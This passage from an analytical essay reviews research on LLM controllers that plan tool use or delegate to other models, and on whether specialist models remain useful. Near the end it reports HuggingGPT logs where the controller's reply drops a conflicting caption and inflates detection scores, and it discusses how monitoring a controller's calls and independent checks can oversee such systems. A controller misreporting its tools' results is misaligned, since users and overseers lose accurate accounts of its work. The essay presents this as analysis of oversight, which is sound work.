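1. A program picks a small piece of the graph, which can be a single tool, a chain or a branching group.
2. GPT-4 writes a request that would need exactly those tools, connected in that way.
3. GPT-4 fills in the inputs for each tool, such as file names.
4. Automatic checks discard items whose plan no longer matches the piece of the graph, and people review the results.

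If the program picks the chain from captioner to speech model, for instance, GPT-4 might write a request to describe beach.jpg aloud. The method produced 17,331 requests for three sets of tools. Every request has a known plan, but some of the pairs are awkward and some of the "correct" plans are doubtful. Three experts rated a sample of 50 on a scale from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.89 for how natural the requests were and 3.66 for how well the plans carried them out.

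The scores below are F1, first for naming the right tools and then for linking them correctly:

| Set of tools | GPT-4, naming | GPT-4, linking | GPT-3.5, naming | GPT-3.5, linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models | 81.5 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 33.4 |
| Multimedia tools | 90.9 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 44.0 |
| Everyday services | 96.9 | 80.5 | 85.4 | 60.7 |

Both models were much worse at linking tools than at naming them. Part of the gap follows from the scoring, since a link counts only if the tools at both ends are right. If GPT-4 gets each Hugging Face tool right 81.5 percent of the time, it gets both ends of a link right about 66 percent of the time. The other 12 points or so would be mistakes about which tool feeds which. (F1 scores aren't simple percentages, so this is a rough guide.)

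A wrong or missing link between tools can do as much damage as a wrong tool. If the plan for the picture of the girl names the pose detector and the image generator but leaves out the link between them, the generator won't receive the pose. HuggingGPT's planning tests ignored the inputs to each task, but TaskBench scores them too. On the Hugging Face tools, GPT-4 scored 60.9 for giving each tool the right inputs with the right values. It may have had an advantage over the other models because it wrote the requests.

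### Getting a whole plan right

A user needs the whole plan to work, which is a stricter standard than an average over its parts. Lu, Liu and Dong (2025) applied this stricter standard in *OrchDAG*, where they also started with graphs and wrote requests to fit them. They took real tools and had a language model invent others that depend on the real tools' results. They gave the matching fields different names so that a planner couldn't link tools just by spotting the same word twice, and they added irrelevant tools to the list.

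GPT-4o predicted the whole graph correctly for 18 to 24 percent of requests, depending on how many worked examples were in the prompt. Claude 4 did so for 15 to 23 percent. These scores are low partly because the graphs are large, averaging almost three layers deep and about three tools wide. A model that gets each call right 83 percent of the time would get a whole eight-call plan right only about 22 percent of the time.

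Lu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with an existing method for rewarding individual tool calls. It got about 60 percent of the steps right but completed no request correctly. Without that training, the same model got 2 or 3 percent of the graphs right when they asked it for the whole graph first. They conclude that planning before acting may help, but a difference of a few requests is weak evidence for that.

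The gap TaskBench found between naming tools and linking them persisted in 2026, at least for the models tested in *DiG-Plan* (Li and Zhang, 2026). The baseline language model scored 0.63 for naming tools but found only 20 percent of the correct links. Li and Zhang blame left-to-right writing, because a model that starts its plan with an unsuitable tool chooses the rest to go with it. They instead used a diffusion language model, which drafts a whole answer and revises it over several passes, to propose the tools, and an ordinary language model to link them. The tool score rose to 0.73, but the share of correct links found rose only to about 27 percent.

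Their direct evidence for the explanation is weaker. In an experiment with two very small networks, ten attempts by the diffusion-style network together covered 94 percent of the right tools, while ten by the left-to-right network covered 32 percent. But the left-to-right network's best attempt was no better than its first, so it had probably given the same answer ten times, and almost any varied set of guesses would have covered more.

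One of Li and Zhang's baselines is close to what Drexler proposed in 2019. It turns the request and every tool's description into vectors and keeps the tools nearest to the request, and the language model then builds a plan from them. The tool score was 0.66 with the nearest 15 of TaskBench's 23 tools, the same as when the language model proposed the tools itself, and 0.57 with the nearest five. Keeping 15 tools removes only eight, so the language model must still have done most of the choosing. The vectors also came from a general-purpose text model, whereas Drexler wanted vectors trained on how well each service performs.

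*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model plans once the tasks and the links between them are settled. The model receives these as a graph, divides the tasks among up to 100 agents (here, separate runs of a language model) and decides how much of each result to pass on. A program then simulates the outcome without running any agents. Ren and colleagues compared nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that passing on the necessary information mattered more than adding agents.

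The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the quality of real runs, but this figure comes from only six models and falls to 0.42 if one of them is left out. Because OrchBench supplies the links, it also does not test whether the newest models have become good at finding them.

### Prompted controllers with other models to call

A plan that differs from the reference plan may still work, so final answers are worth measuring too. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), mostly at Nvidia, measured the final answers of controllers that could call other language models. They gave each controller basic tools, such as web search and a program for running code, then added GPT-5, its cheaper version GPT-5-mini, two other general models, a coding model and two mathematics models. Each controller made one call at a time, as in Visual ChatGPT, for up to 50 turns.

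Their hardest test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. They used only the questions without images. The table gives the percentage of questions that each prompted controller answered correctly:

| Controller | No tools | Basic tools | Basic tools and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
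| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |

GPT-5's score fell 14 points when it could call other models, leaving it slightly below its score with no tools. Averaged over three tests, it called the weaker GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task and a separate copy of GPT-5 2.7 times.

The other controllers improved because the pool contained GPT-5, which was stronger than any of them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, called GPT-5 six times per task, so its rise from 4.7 to 30.6 percent mostly reflects GPT-5's ability. It also saved little money. A task cost 27.6 cents on average with Qwen3-8B as the controller and 30.2 cents with GPT-5 working alone with basic tools. No prompted controller in the table beat GPT-5's 35.1 percent, so the best policy available to them was to pass the question to GPT-5 and let it answer alone.

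In a pilot study with 300 of the exam's questions, Su and colleagues told the controllers to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B sent 73 percent of its calls to GPT-5, while GPT-5 sent 98 percent of its calls to GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. The researchers interpret GPT-5's behaviour as a bias towards models from its own family. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 followed the instruction to keep costs down and overestimated GPT-5-mini. Either explanation implies that it misjudged what GPT-5-mini could do, but the second is also consistent with the fall in its average cost, from 30.2 cents with basic tools to 17.8 cents with the full set.

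### Training a controller

Su and colleagues concluded that prompting wasn't enough, so they trained Qwen3-8B to be a controller by reinforcement learning. For each training task, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts. A program scores each rollout on whether it solved the task, what it cost, how long it took and how often it called each tool. The program rescales each measure across the task's rollouts so that the worst value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. For tool calls, the fewest becomes 0 and the most becomes 1. It then multiplies each measure by a weight between 0 and 1, reflecting how much the user cares about it, and adds up the results. This sum is the rollout's reward, unless the rollout didn't solve the task, in which case the reward is zero.

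Suppose the user gives the outcome a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5, and doesn't care about anything else. The model makes three attempts at one task. Rollout A solves it for 10 cents, B solves it for 30 cents, and C fails after spending 5 cents. A's reward is:

```
cost score = (30 - 10) / (30 - 5)    = 0.8
reward     = (1 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.8)   = 1.4
```

B was the most expensive, so its cost score is 0 and its reward is 1. C was the cheapest, so its cost score is 1, but its reward is 0 because it failed.

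The next step compares each reward with the others in its group. The mean of 1.4, 1 and 0 is 0.8, and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.59. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantage of each rollout:

| Rollout | Solved? | Cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 cents | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| B | Yes | 30 cents | 1 | 0.34 |
| C | No | 5 cents | 0 | -1.36 |

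Training then adjusts the weights to make the text the model wrote in A more likely, in B slightly more likely and in C less likely. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the model from changing too abruptly. Most of the trained controllers of 2025 and 2026 use some form of this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

If failure did not score zero, C would have earned 0.5 for being cheap, and a user who gave the outcome a weight of only 0.3 would have been training the model to prefer C's cheap failure to B's expensive success. B's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group. If the third rollout had also solved the task for 5 cents, B would have been the worst of the three, and training would have made its text less likely.

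This process doesn't mark individual calls as good or bad. If a rollout includes a pointless web search, the search gets the same credit as the call that solved the task. Over thousands of tasks, rollouts without pointless searches should do a little better, so the model should learn to make fewer of them.

The preference weights can express specific wishes. In one of the researchers' examples, a user has confidential information on a company server and wants to avoid sending it to outside services. The weights for local search and two open models are 1, and all the others, including the weight for accuracy, are 0. Accuracy still affects the reward, because an unsolved task receives none. A flaw in this part of the design is that the reward rises with the number of calls to a preferred tool, which encourages the controller to call that tool more often than the task requires.

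To get enough tasks with checkable answers, Su and colleagues combined an existing set of questions with 4,063 invented tasks in ten areas, such as railways, medicine and restaurants. A language model generated the tasks, along with a database for each area and the tools for using it. A rollout solves one of these tasks if the database ends up with the right contents and the controller has dealt with the right entries and mentioned any information the user needed. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so a controller that had only learned to call GPT-5 would have done badly whenever GPT-5 was missing or expensive.

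### A small controller with stronger tools

The trained controller, Orchestrator-8B, did better than GPT-5 with basic tools on all three of the researchers' tests: Humanity's Last Exam, FRAMES and τ²-Bench. FRAMES has 824 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. Costs and times are averages per task over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

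| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted, with all tools | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 minutes |
| Orchestrator-8B, with all tools | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 minutes |

The last two rows show the same model, with the same tools, before and after training. Training raised its score on each test by 6 to 8 points and cut the cost by two thirds. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to choose models better than it does with prompting alone.

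The lead over GPT-5 is much less certain. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, and with that many, chance alone can move the difference between two systems by a point or two. The lead on τ²-Bench also depends on which GPT-5 score one uses, since OpenAI reported 84.2 percent and Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7. All of these scores are from 2025. The difference in cost is too large to be due to chance and is the more useful result.

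During training, GPT-5 also judged whether an answer matched the correct one. This is easy for a name or a date, but whenever GPT-5 accepted a wrong answer, training rewarded the controller for it. GPT-5 was also one of the tools, so it sometimes judged answers it had helped produce.

Su and colleagues then replaced the models in the pool with others that the controller had not used in training. The new pool had no GPT-5, and its strongest models were from Anthropic's Claude family. Orchestrator-8B scored 22.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench. It was still the best controller on each test, and the cheapest. But its scores on Humanity's Last Exam and τ²-Bench fell sharply because the available models were weaker.

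With both pools, the trained controller scored higher than the strongest model it could call. It beat GPT-5 by 2 to 2.5 points with the original pool. With the new pool, it beat Claude Opus 4.1 using basic tools by 2 to 3 points on two tests and by 10 points on FRAMES. Good choices by the controller therefore raise the score, but the score depends mostly on the best model in the pool.

The new pool was even worse for GPT-5 as a prompted controller. It scored 44.8 percent on τ²-Bench, compared with 77.7 percent when it had only basic tools and did the work itself. It still had those tools, but it delegated work that it should have kept. A model that is good at a task can evidently still be bad at judging which other models can do it.

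ToolOrchestra's controller is weaker than its main tools, whereas HuggingGPT's controller was the only broadly capable part of its system and each expert model did one thing. Orchestrator-8B was trained from a model that answered only 4.7 percent of the exam's questions with basic tools, and the system it coordinates answers 37.1 percent. This fits Drexler's claim that a coordinator needs little of the specialists' knowledge.

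Having GPT-5 as a tool also changes what the controller does. Orchestrator-8B can pass a difficult question to GPT-5 almost whole, and GPT-5 can then make its own plan for answering it. Some of the controller's skill must therefore lie in choosing when a question is worth GPT-5's price, which is more like purchasing than composing a plan. The outcome for Soares's dilemma is mixed. The system depends on one part with general intelligence, as he predicted, but that part is a tool and the controller decides when to use it.

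### Other trained controllers

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, trained a controller called the Conductor that plans everything in advance, as HuggingGPT's does. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question, the Conductor writes up to five subtasks in plain English, assigns a model to each, and lists which earlier answers that model may see. For example, given a programming problem about counting parts of a list, it has one model devise an efficient method and another implement it in Python.

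The Conductor's reward is simpler than ToolOrchestra's. A plan earns 0 if the program can't read it, 0.5 if it runs but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training used only 960 problems. Across seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, the Conductor averaged 77.3 percent and GPT-5, the best model it could call, averaged 74.8, so the lead was again between two and three points. All its workers were general language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

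Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the Conductor, and comparing it with the larger one separates choosing from planning better than anything in ToolOrchestra. By the end of training, both versions chose the same workers in the same proportions. The larger one still scored higher on programming problems, which the researchers attribute to the instructions it wrote for the workers. So a very small model could learn which worker to use, but dividing a problem and explaining each part took a more capable one.

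In another version, the Conductor sees the result of its first plan and can write a second. On BigCodeBench, a programming test on which GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the second plans gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini, and the score rose from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. The gain is small, but it is a measured example of the benefit that people expected from step-by-step controllers in 2023.

Cui, Xie and colleagues (*Uno-Orchestra*, 2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to decide whether a request needs dividing, to divide it if so, and to choose a model for each part. It chooses from nine commercial general models, whose prices per token differ by a factor of more than 100. They first trained it on 61,201 successful examples from a stronger controller, then by reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that controller had failed.

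Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0 percent over 13 tests, at about 10 cents per question. The best competing system averaged about 66 percent and cost $1.21. Cui and colleagues describe this 11-point lead as roughly 16 percent, which is a relative figure. Before any training, the same model with the same pool averaged 48.1 percent. Training it to imitate the stronger controller raised the average to 61.3 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 77.0 percent.

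I would trust the improvement from training more than the lead over other systems. -->

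## Whether specialist models still add anything

HuggingGPT's controller called captioners, object detectors and speech models. The trained controllers of 2025 and 2026 mostly call other general models, such as GPT-5. This roughly fits Barnett's expectation that developers would build a few general models and adapt them to many tasks. But researchers tested those controllers mainly on written questions, where an object detector is no use, so the controllers' choice of tools is weak evidence about whether specialist models still add anything.

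### What happened to HuggingGPT's task types

Shen and colleagues gave an example of an expert model for each of their 24 task types. Whether a general model can do one of these tasks alone depends first on the kinds of data it accepts and produces.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, accepts text and images and produces only text, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (2026) lists the same inputs and outputs for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. These models can caption a photograph or answer a question about it, which HuggingGPT's controller could not do, but they cannot produce speech or images. However, Google built its Gemini models to accept sound and video, and OpenAI's GPT-4o could produce both speech and images.

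| Task types | Number | An expert model from 2023 | What general models do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, summarisation and other text tasks | 8 | BART | The task itself |
| Captioning, image classification, questions about images and documents | 4 | ViLT | The task itself |
| Object detection and segmentation | 2 | DETR | The task itself, but less precisely than specialists in 2025 |
| Speech and other sound | 4 | wav2vec 2.0 | Some handle sound, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5 need a separate model |
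| Making and editing images | 3 | Stable Diffusion | Some draw, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5 need a separate model |
| Making and classifying video | 2 | VideoMAE | Some accept video, but making realistic footage usually takes a separate model |
| Classifying tables of measurements | 1 | FlowFormer | Small tables themselves, large ones with a program or a separate model |

The first two rows cover 12 of the 24 types, and for these a controller rarely needs an expert model any more.

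Image generation is harder to classify. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, credits the article's illustration to "OpenAI ChatGPT-Images-2.6", so OpenAI evidently still names its image generator separately. This doesn't prove that the generator is a separate network, because a company can sell one ability of a general model as a separate product.

A general model can sometimes write code instead of calling a generator. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its latest general model, describes the model making animations and educational videos with sound this way. HuggingGPT could not add a soundtrack to its video of an astronaut. A model that writes code can, and it could also draw the astronaut as a cartoon, but it would still need a video generator for footage that looks filmed.

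A model that can do a task alone may still do it much better with tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives scores for GDP.pdf, a test with 100 real-world requests about PDF files. Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8 percent of them unaided, 72.7 percent inside a harness (a program that manages a model's steps) and 87.6 percent with Python tools. Python can crop a page, enlarge a small table or add up a column without a specialist model. It can also run a small text-recognition model, so specialists may have contributed to the gain, but ordinary software probably accounts for most of it.

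### GPT-4o against specialist vision models

Detection and segmentation are the image tasks where a general model's answer in words is least convenient, because the user wants positions or outlines. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, compared seven general models with specialists on these tasks and four others. The team, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), had to find a way to get boxes and outlines out of models that mostly return text. For detection, the method was:

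1. The model names every object in the photograph.
2. For each object, a program cuts the photograph into a grid of nine cells and asks the model whether each cell contains part of the object.
3. The program discards the empty cells and repeats the question on the remaining area, until only the object is left.

The edges of the remaining area become the object's box. This works much better than asking for coordinates directly. On a lenient measure that accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by half, GPT-4o scored 60.6 with the zooming method and 17.7 without it.

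Zooming reduces precision because an edge can fall only on a grid line. The researchers therefore also scored the specialists under the same restriction. In the table, overlap is the area the predicted and true regions share, as a percentage of the total area they cover. The last two rows are correlations, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Specialist | Specialist with the same restriction | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
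| Classifying photographs (percent right) | 90.9 | not reported | 77.2 |
| Detecting objects (average precision) | 80.2 | 51.5 | 31.9 |
| Labelling every region (overlap) | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Outlining the object at a given point (overlap) | 80.9 | 72.4 | 59.1 |
| Ranking regions by distance | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Judging how far surfaces face left or right | 0.80 | 0.64 | -0.14 |

The specialist detector, Co-DETR, led GPT-4o by 48 points, but 29 of those points disappear when Co-DETR has to use the grid. The other 20 or so come from GPT-4o's own mistakes. Ramachandran and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would have scored 41.6 if it had named the same objects but chosen every cell correctly, and 50.1 if it had also named every object correctly. So the mistakes divide about equally between naming the objects and locating them.

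GPT-4o did slightly outscore 4M-21, a single network trained on many vision tasks, at detection when both were restricted to a grid. 4M-21 scored 30.7 with the grid and 47.7 without it, and a user who has 4M-21 has no reason to use the grid.

The general models were worst at geometry. GPT-4o's negative correlation in the last row means it tended to confuse left-facing surfaces with right-facing ones. Several models also rated whatever was higher in a picture as farther away, which is often correct for landscapes but wrong for ceilings. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better at geometry. One of them, o4-mini, scored 0.22 on the left-right test, although it was worse than GPT-4o at classification and detection.

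The detection test was easy in some ways. Ramachandran and colleagues used about 1,700 photographs with only one object of each kind, so no model had to separate overlapping chairs, for example. That may explain why the older detector DETR scored 58.7, well above its usual 43.5. The test also doesn't measure which kind of model is better at counting.

All of these general models are now out of date, and newer ones read images better. On a chart-reading test without tools, Anthropic reports 44.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon by looking at the screen, whereas earlier Claude models needed an elaborate helper program to play. The gap in detection has probably narrowed, but these results don't show by how much because neither task involves drawing a tight box around an object.

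Ramachandran and colleagues expect direct training on these tasks to close most of the gap between specialist models and future general models that can produce any kind of output. They tried a version of GPT-4o that could draw its answers as images, but it invented objects and moved others out of position, so in 2025 the ability to produce images wasn't enough to close the gap.

### Predictors trained on scientific data

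Scientific work gives the best reasons to expect specialists to last. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Mythos 5 designed proteins with the help of protein design and bioinformatics software. Without human assistance, it matched or beat skilled people using such tools, and the company's protein designers found that it made parts of drug design about ten times faster. (Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.)

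Protein design software often includes several trained networks. One generates a shape for the new protein, another generates a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold checks whether it would. A language model can run these in order, read their scores and decide which candidates to keep. HuggingGPT's controller did the same job with a pose detector and an image generator.

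Anthropic tested the language model and its software together, so the result doesn't separate their contributions. The company's later scores hint at the language model's share. On a 24-hour test of designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent. If both used the same software, the better language model accounts for the six-point gain. Measuring the software's contribution would require a second test in which the same model designs the proteins without any trained predictor.

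A language model would probably do badly at predicting a protein's structure without a specialist model. It can read the protein's sequence, which biologists write as a string of letters, but the structure is a set of positions in space. A protein of 300 amino acids has around 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each atom needs three coordinates. The language model would have to produce about 7,200 numbers that are all consistent with one another.

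The usual training of a language model is poorly suited to predicting protein structures. It penalises the model for predicting the wrong next token and has no built-in measure of distance. If the true coordinate is 41.27, writing 91.27 puts the atom far from its proper place, while writing 41.28 hardly moves it, yet each is wrong by a single digit. Developers can instead train a structure predictor by penalising the distance between the predicted and true positions. They can also ignore the protein's orientation, since rotating a protein changes its coordinates but not its structure.

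The volume of data is another obstacle. One of the models in HuggingGPT's list, FlowFormer, looks for leukaemia cells in blood or bone marrow samples. A laboratory machine passes the cells through a laser one at a time and records several measurements of each. A sample of 300,000 cells with ten measurements each would produce three million numbers, or at least six million tokens at two tokens per number. Claude Fable 5 accepts about one million tokens. Even if the sample fit, reading it once would cost $48 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens. A small network that takes the numbers directly can process the sample on an ordinary graphics card.

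None of this rules out a general model doing the work. Developers could train one on protein structures and give it a separate output for coordinates, although the specialist would then be a component of the general model. A language model that writes code could also train a specialist itself if it had enough labelled samples. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for improving machine learning systems through repeated experiments, which is close to what this would require. A language model that trained the specialist would replace the people who developed FlowFormer, but a separate predictor would still analyse the blood samples. In his 2019 report, Drexler assigned the development of specialists to services that develop new services.

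### Choosing among versions of one model

Some systems that choose between models don't use specialists. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes the version of GPT-5 released in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models.

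Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one model (Fortune, 2025), and critics blamed the router for disappointing answers. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to reasoning models, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to saving money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives more weight to users' tendency to prefer quick answers over better but slower ones. Both explanations could be true, and neither concerns specialist skills.

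Choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model differs from choosing a specialist. Suppose a user has 100 questions. The fast model costs 1 cent per question and can answer 70 of them. The reasoning model costs 10 cents per question and can answer all 100.

| Policy | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fast model | 70 | $1.00 |
| Always use the reasoning model | 100 | $10.00 |
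| Route every question perfectly | 100 | $3.70 |

A perfect router saves $6.30, but it can't produce more right answers than the reasoning model alone. A company that doesn't trust its router can send everything to the stronger model and pay more. (Real models don't overlap so neatly, and a weaker one sometimes gets a question right that a stronger one gets wrong.)

A controller choosing among specialist models often can't fall back on a more capable general model. If the user wants a recording of a poem, GPT-5's reasoning model can't make one, because it produces only text. Choosing the wrong model also has different consequences. A router that picks the fast model for a hard question may return a poor answer, while a controller that sends a photograph to a speech model gets an error message.

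Developers can also build the choice of speed into a single model, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-5. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 as a model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 automatically adjusts the length of its reasoning to the question. The same paper argues that OpenAI's way of presenting GPT-5 makes it unclear what counts as one model. This matters for Drexler's argument because the number of models counted in a system can change with how the company packages them, even if the skills available to the user stay the same.

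### Humanity's Last Exam in 2026

In 2025, the highest score Su and colleagues reported on Humanity's Last Exam was 37.1 percent, by a trained controller that could call GPT-5 and several other models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and reports that this single model scores 74.2 percent with tools, twice the controller's score.

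That is strong evidence of progress in general models, but it doesn't show that combining models has stopped helping. The 2025 controller scored 37.1 percent, but it depended on GPT-5, which scored 35.1 percent with basic tools, so the controller added only about two points. A similar controller that could call a much stronger model might also score far above 37.1 percent. To find out whether a controller still adds anything, researchers would have to compare Claude Fable 5.2 alone with a controller that can call it, using the same tools and budget.

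The two scores also come from different conditions. Su and colleagues left out the questions with images, and their controller was cheap to run. Anthropic's scores are for each model at its highest available effort, which usually costs more. "With tools" can mean anything from a web search to a program that runs many copies of the model at once.

Scores with and without tools give a rough estimate of how much the tools contribute. CodingFleet, a software company's website, reproduces Anthropic's figures for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.5 percent with them. GPT-5 rose from 23.4 to 35.1 percent in the 2025 tests. The newer model gained fewer points, but it also had fewer errors to fix. Tools eliminated 18 percent of Claude Fable 5's errors and 15 percent of GPT-5's, so on these figures the stronger model benefited about as much as the weaker one.

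The exam is a poor test of whether specialist models are useful, because its questions have short written answers and hardly any would be easier with an object detector or a speech model. Even if Claude Fable 5.2 scored 100 percent, it would still need another model to read text aloud.

### Skill, cost, speed and access

A controller might call another model because that model has a skill the controller lacks, costs less, works faster, or has access to something the controller can't use.

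Greater skill is now a much weaker reason to use specialist models for text and for simple questions about images. Specialists beat ChatGPT on all 25 of Kocoń and colleagues' tests in 2023, but OpenAI has replaced that model many times since. For precise positions and shapes, the 2025 results still clearly favour specialists. For proteins and blood samples, the argument for specialists rests more on how the models work than on a direct test. When all of a system's parts are general models, combining them has added little skill, about two or three points in the studies of trained controllers.

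Cost is a better-supported reason. Su and colleagues' trained controller did slightly better than GPT-5 for less than a third of the price. The saving from a specialist can be larger. The EPFL method finds three objects in a photograph by asking a general model to name them, then asking it up to 108 questions about grid cells over four rounds of zooming. DETR finds all three in a single run of a much smaller network. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because Ramachandran and colleagues designed the EPFL method for testing and don't recommend it for practical use. Asking the general model for the coordinates directly is cheaper, but it gave much worse bounding boxes.

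Small specialist models can still help with tracking movement, where speed matters most. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 took 108 seconds to produce its first token. Lower reasoning effort should shorten that delay, but a warehouse robot has to update a person's location several times a second, which a small detector can do. The same delay hardly matters for a written report that takes an hour.

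Of the reasons to use specialist models, access depends least on how good general models are. A hospital may have to keep patients' scans on its own computers, which rules out a general model that runs only on another company's servers, however accurate it is. Developers also restrict what their strongest models will do. When Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about biology, most Claude applications send it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and they send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for fuller access. Until they have it, a protein predictor on their own computer may be more useful to them than a general model that is better at almost every other task.

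## Whether the plan and the parts stay open to inspection

In his 2019 report, Drexler assumed that neural networks would remain hard to understand from the inside. "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception," he wrote. He therefore based his case for safety on what engineers can control from outside each network: its task, the information it receives, and the other systems that check its work.

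### Control from outside

Part of Drexler's argument for bounded tasks is that unneeded abilities use computation, so developers who want an efficient system will leave them out. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. The argument still holds for an object detector such as DETR, but language models have weakened it, since the model that planned HuggingGPT's tasks could also translate and write code.

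Limits on information apply to any kind of network. A component can't pass on information it never received and couldn't infer. HuggingGPT's image generator receives the words "a girl reading a book" and a stick figure, so it can't reveal anything else from the user's conversation. Engineers can also decide whether a component keeps memory from one task to the next.

Drexler borrows checks from ordinary engineering, where several teams may propose designs, outsiders review them and testers try to break them. AI services could play all these roles, as long as they differ enough not to make the same mistakes.

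He also suggests watching which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it called one for synthesising neurotoxins, the call could trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how the system or the service worked internally.

Drexler did not think these measures were sufficient. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warned that services working together could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". Inspecting each part separately therefore can't establish that the combination is safe. Drexler said the conditions for avoiding such behaviors needed further study.

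HuggingGPT keeps these safeguards for its expert models much better than for its controller:

| Safeguard | Expert models | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | One kind of task each | Interprets any request, but can call only 24 types of task |
| Limited information | The inputs for one task | The conversation, the plan and the results |
| Independent checks | No stage requires them | No stage requires them |
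| Record of what it did | Its inputs and its result | The plan and the reply, with a stated reason for some choices |

The controller also determines what the expert models receive. Nielsen and colleagues' Conductor goes further by listing which earlier answers each worker may see. Such limits help if a worker mishandles information, but they don't protect against a bad controller. Engineers would have to build that protection into the surrounding program, for example by blocking any call that sends a patient's name to an outside company.

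Watching the controller's calls works best when the tools are narrow. A call to a pose detector reveals a lot about what the controller is doing. GPT-5 can do so many different things that a call to it reveals very little by itself, so whoever monitors the system also has to read the instructions.

### HuggingGPT's printed logs

Shen and colleagues printed the plans, results and replies from several demonstrations, so a reader can compare them. In one, a user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing. The controller sends the picture to three expert models:

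| Expert model | Result |
|---|---|
| Image classifier | Tiger, with a score of 0.89 |
| Captioner | "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock" |
| Visual question answering | "sitting" (0.83), then "laying down" (0.74) |

The controller replied that the animal was a tiger and was lying down. This may well be right, but the reply doesn't mention the zebra. For the posture, the controller used the question-answering model's second choice instead of its first, "sitting". The second choice agrees with the caption, so the controller may have relied on the caption for the posture but not for the animal. The log doesn't include the controller's reasons.

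Anyone who reads the log can find the conflict in seconds, while a user who sees only the reply has no reason to look for one. HuggingGPT ran three models on the same picture, which is most of what Drexler's kind of check requires. But it has no separate stage for comparing their results. It leaves the comparison to the controller, which can settle a disagreement while writing the reply without recording it.

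In another demonstration, the user asks for an edge drawing of a photograph of an airliner, and then for a picture of a zoo based on the drawing. The printed plan for the second request uses the file name of the original photograph instead of the drawing's. The reply describes the job backwards, as turning the words "a photo of a zoo" into an edge drawing. When the user asks for the objects in the new picture, the detector finds two giraffes and two zebras, so a model evidently did generate a picture of a zoo. One giraffe has a score of 0.969 in the log, but every animal's score in the reply is at least 0.997.

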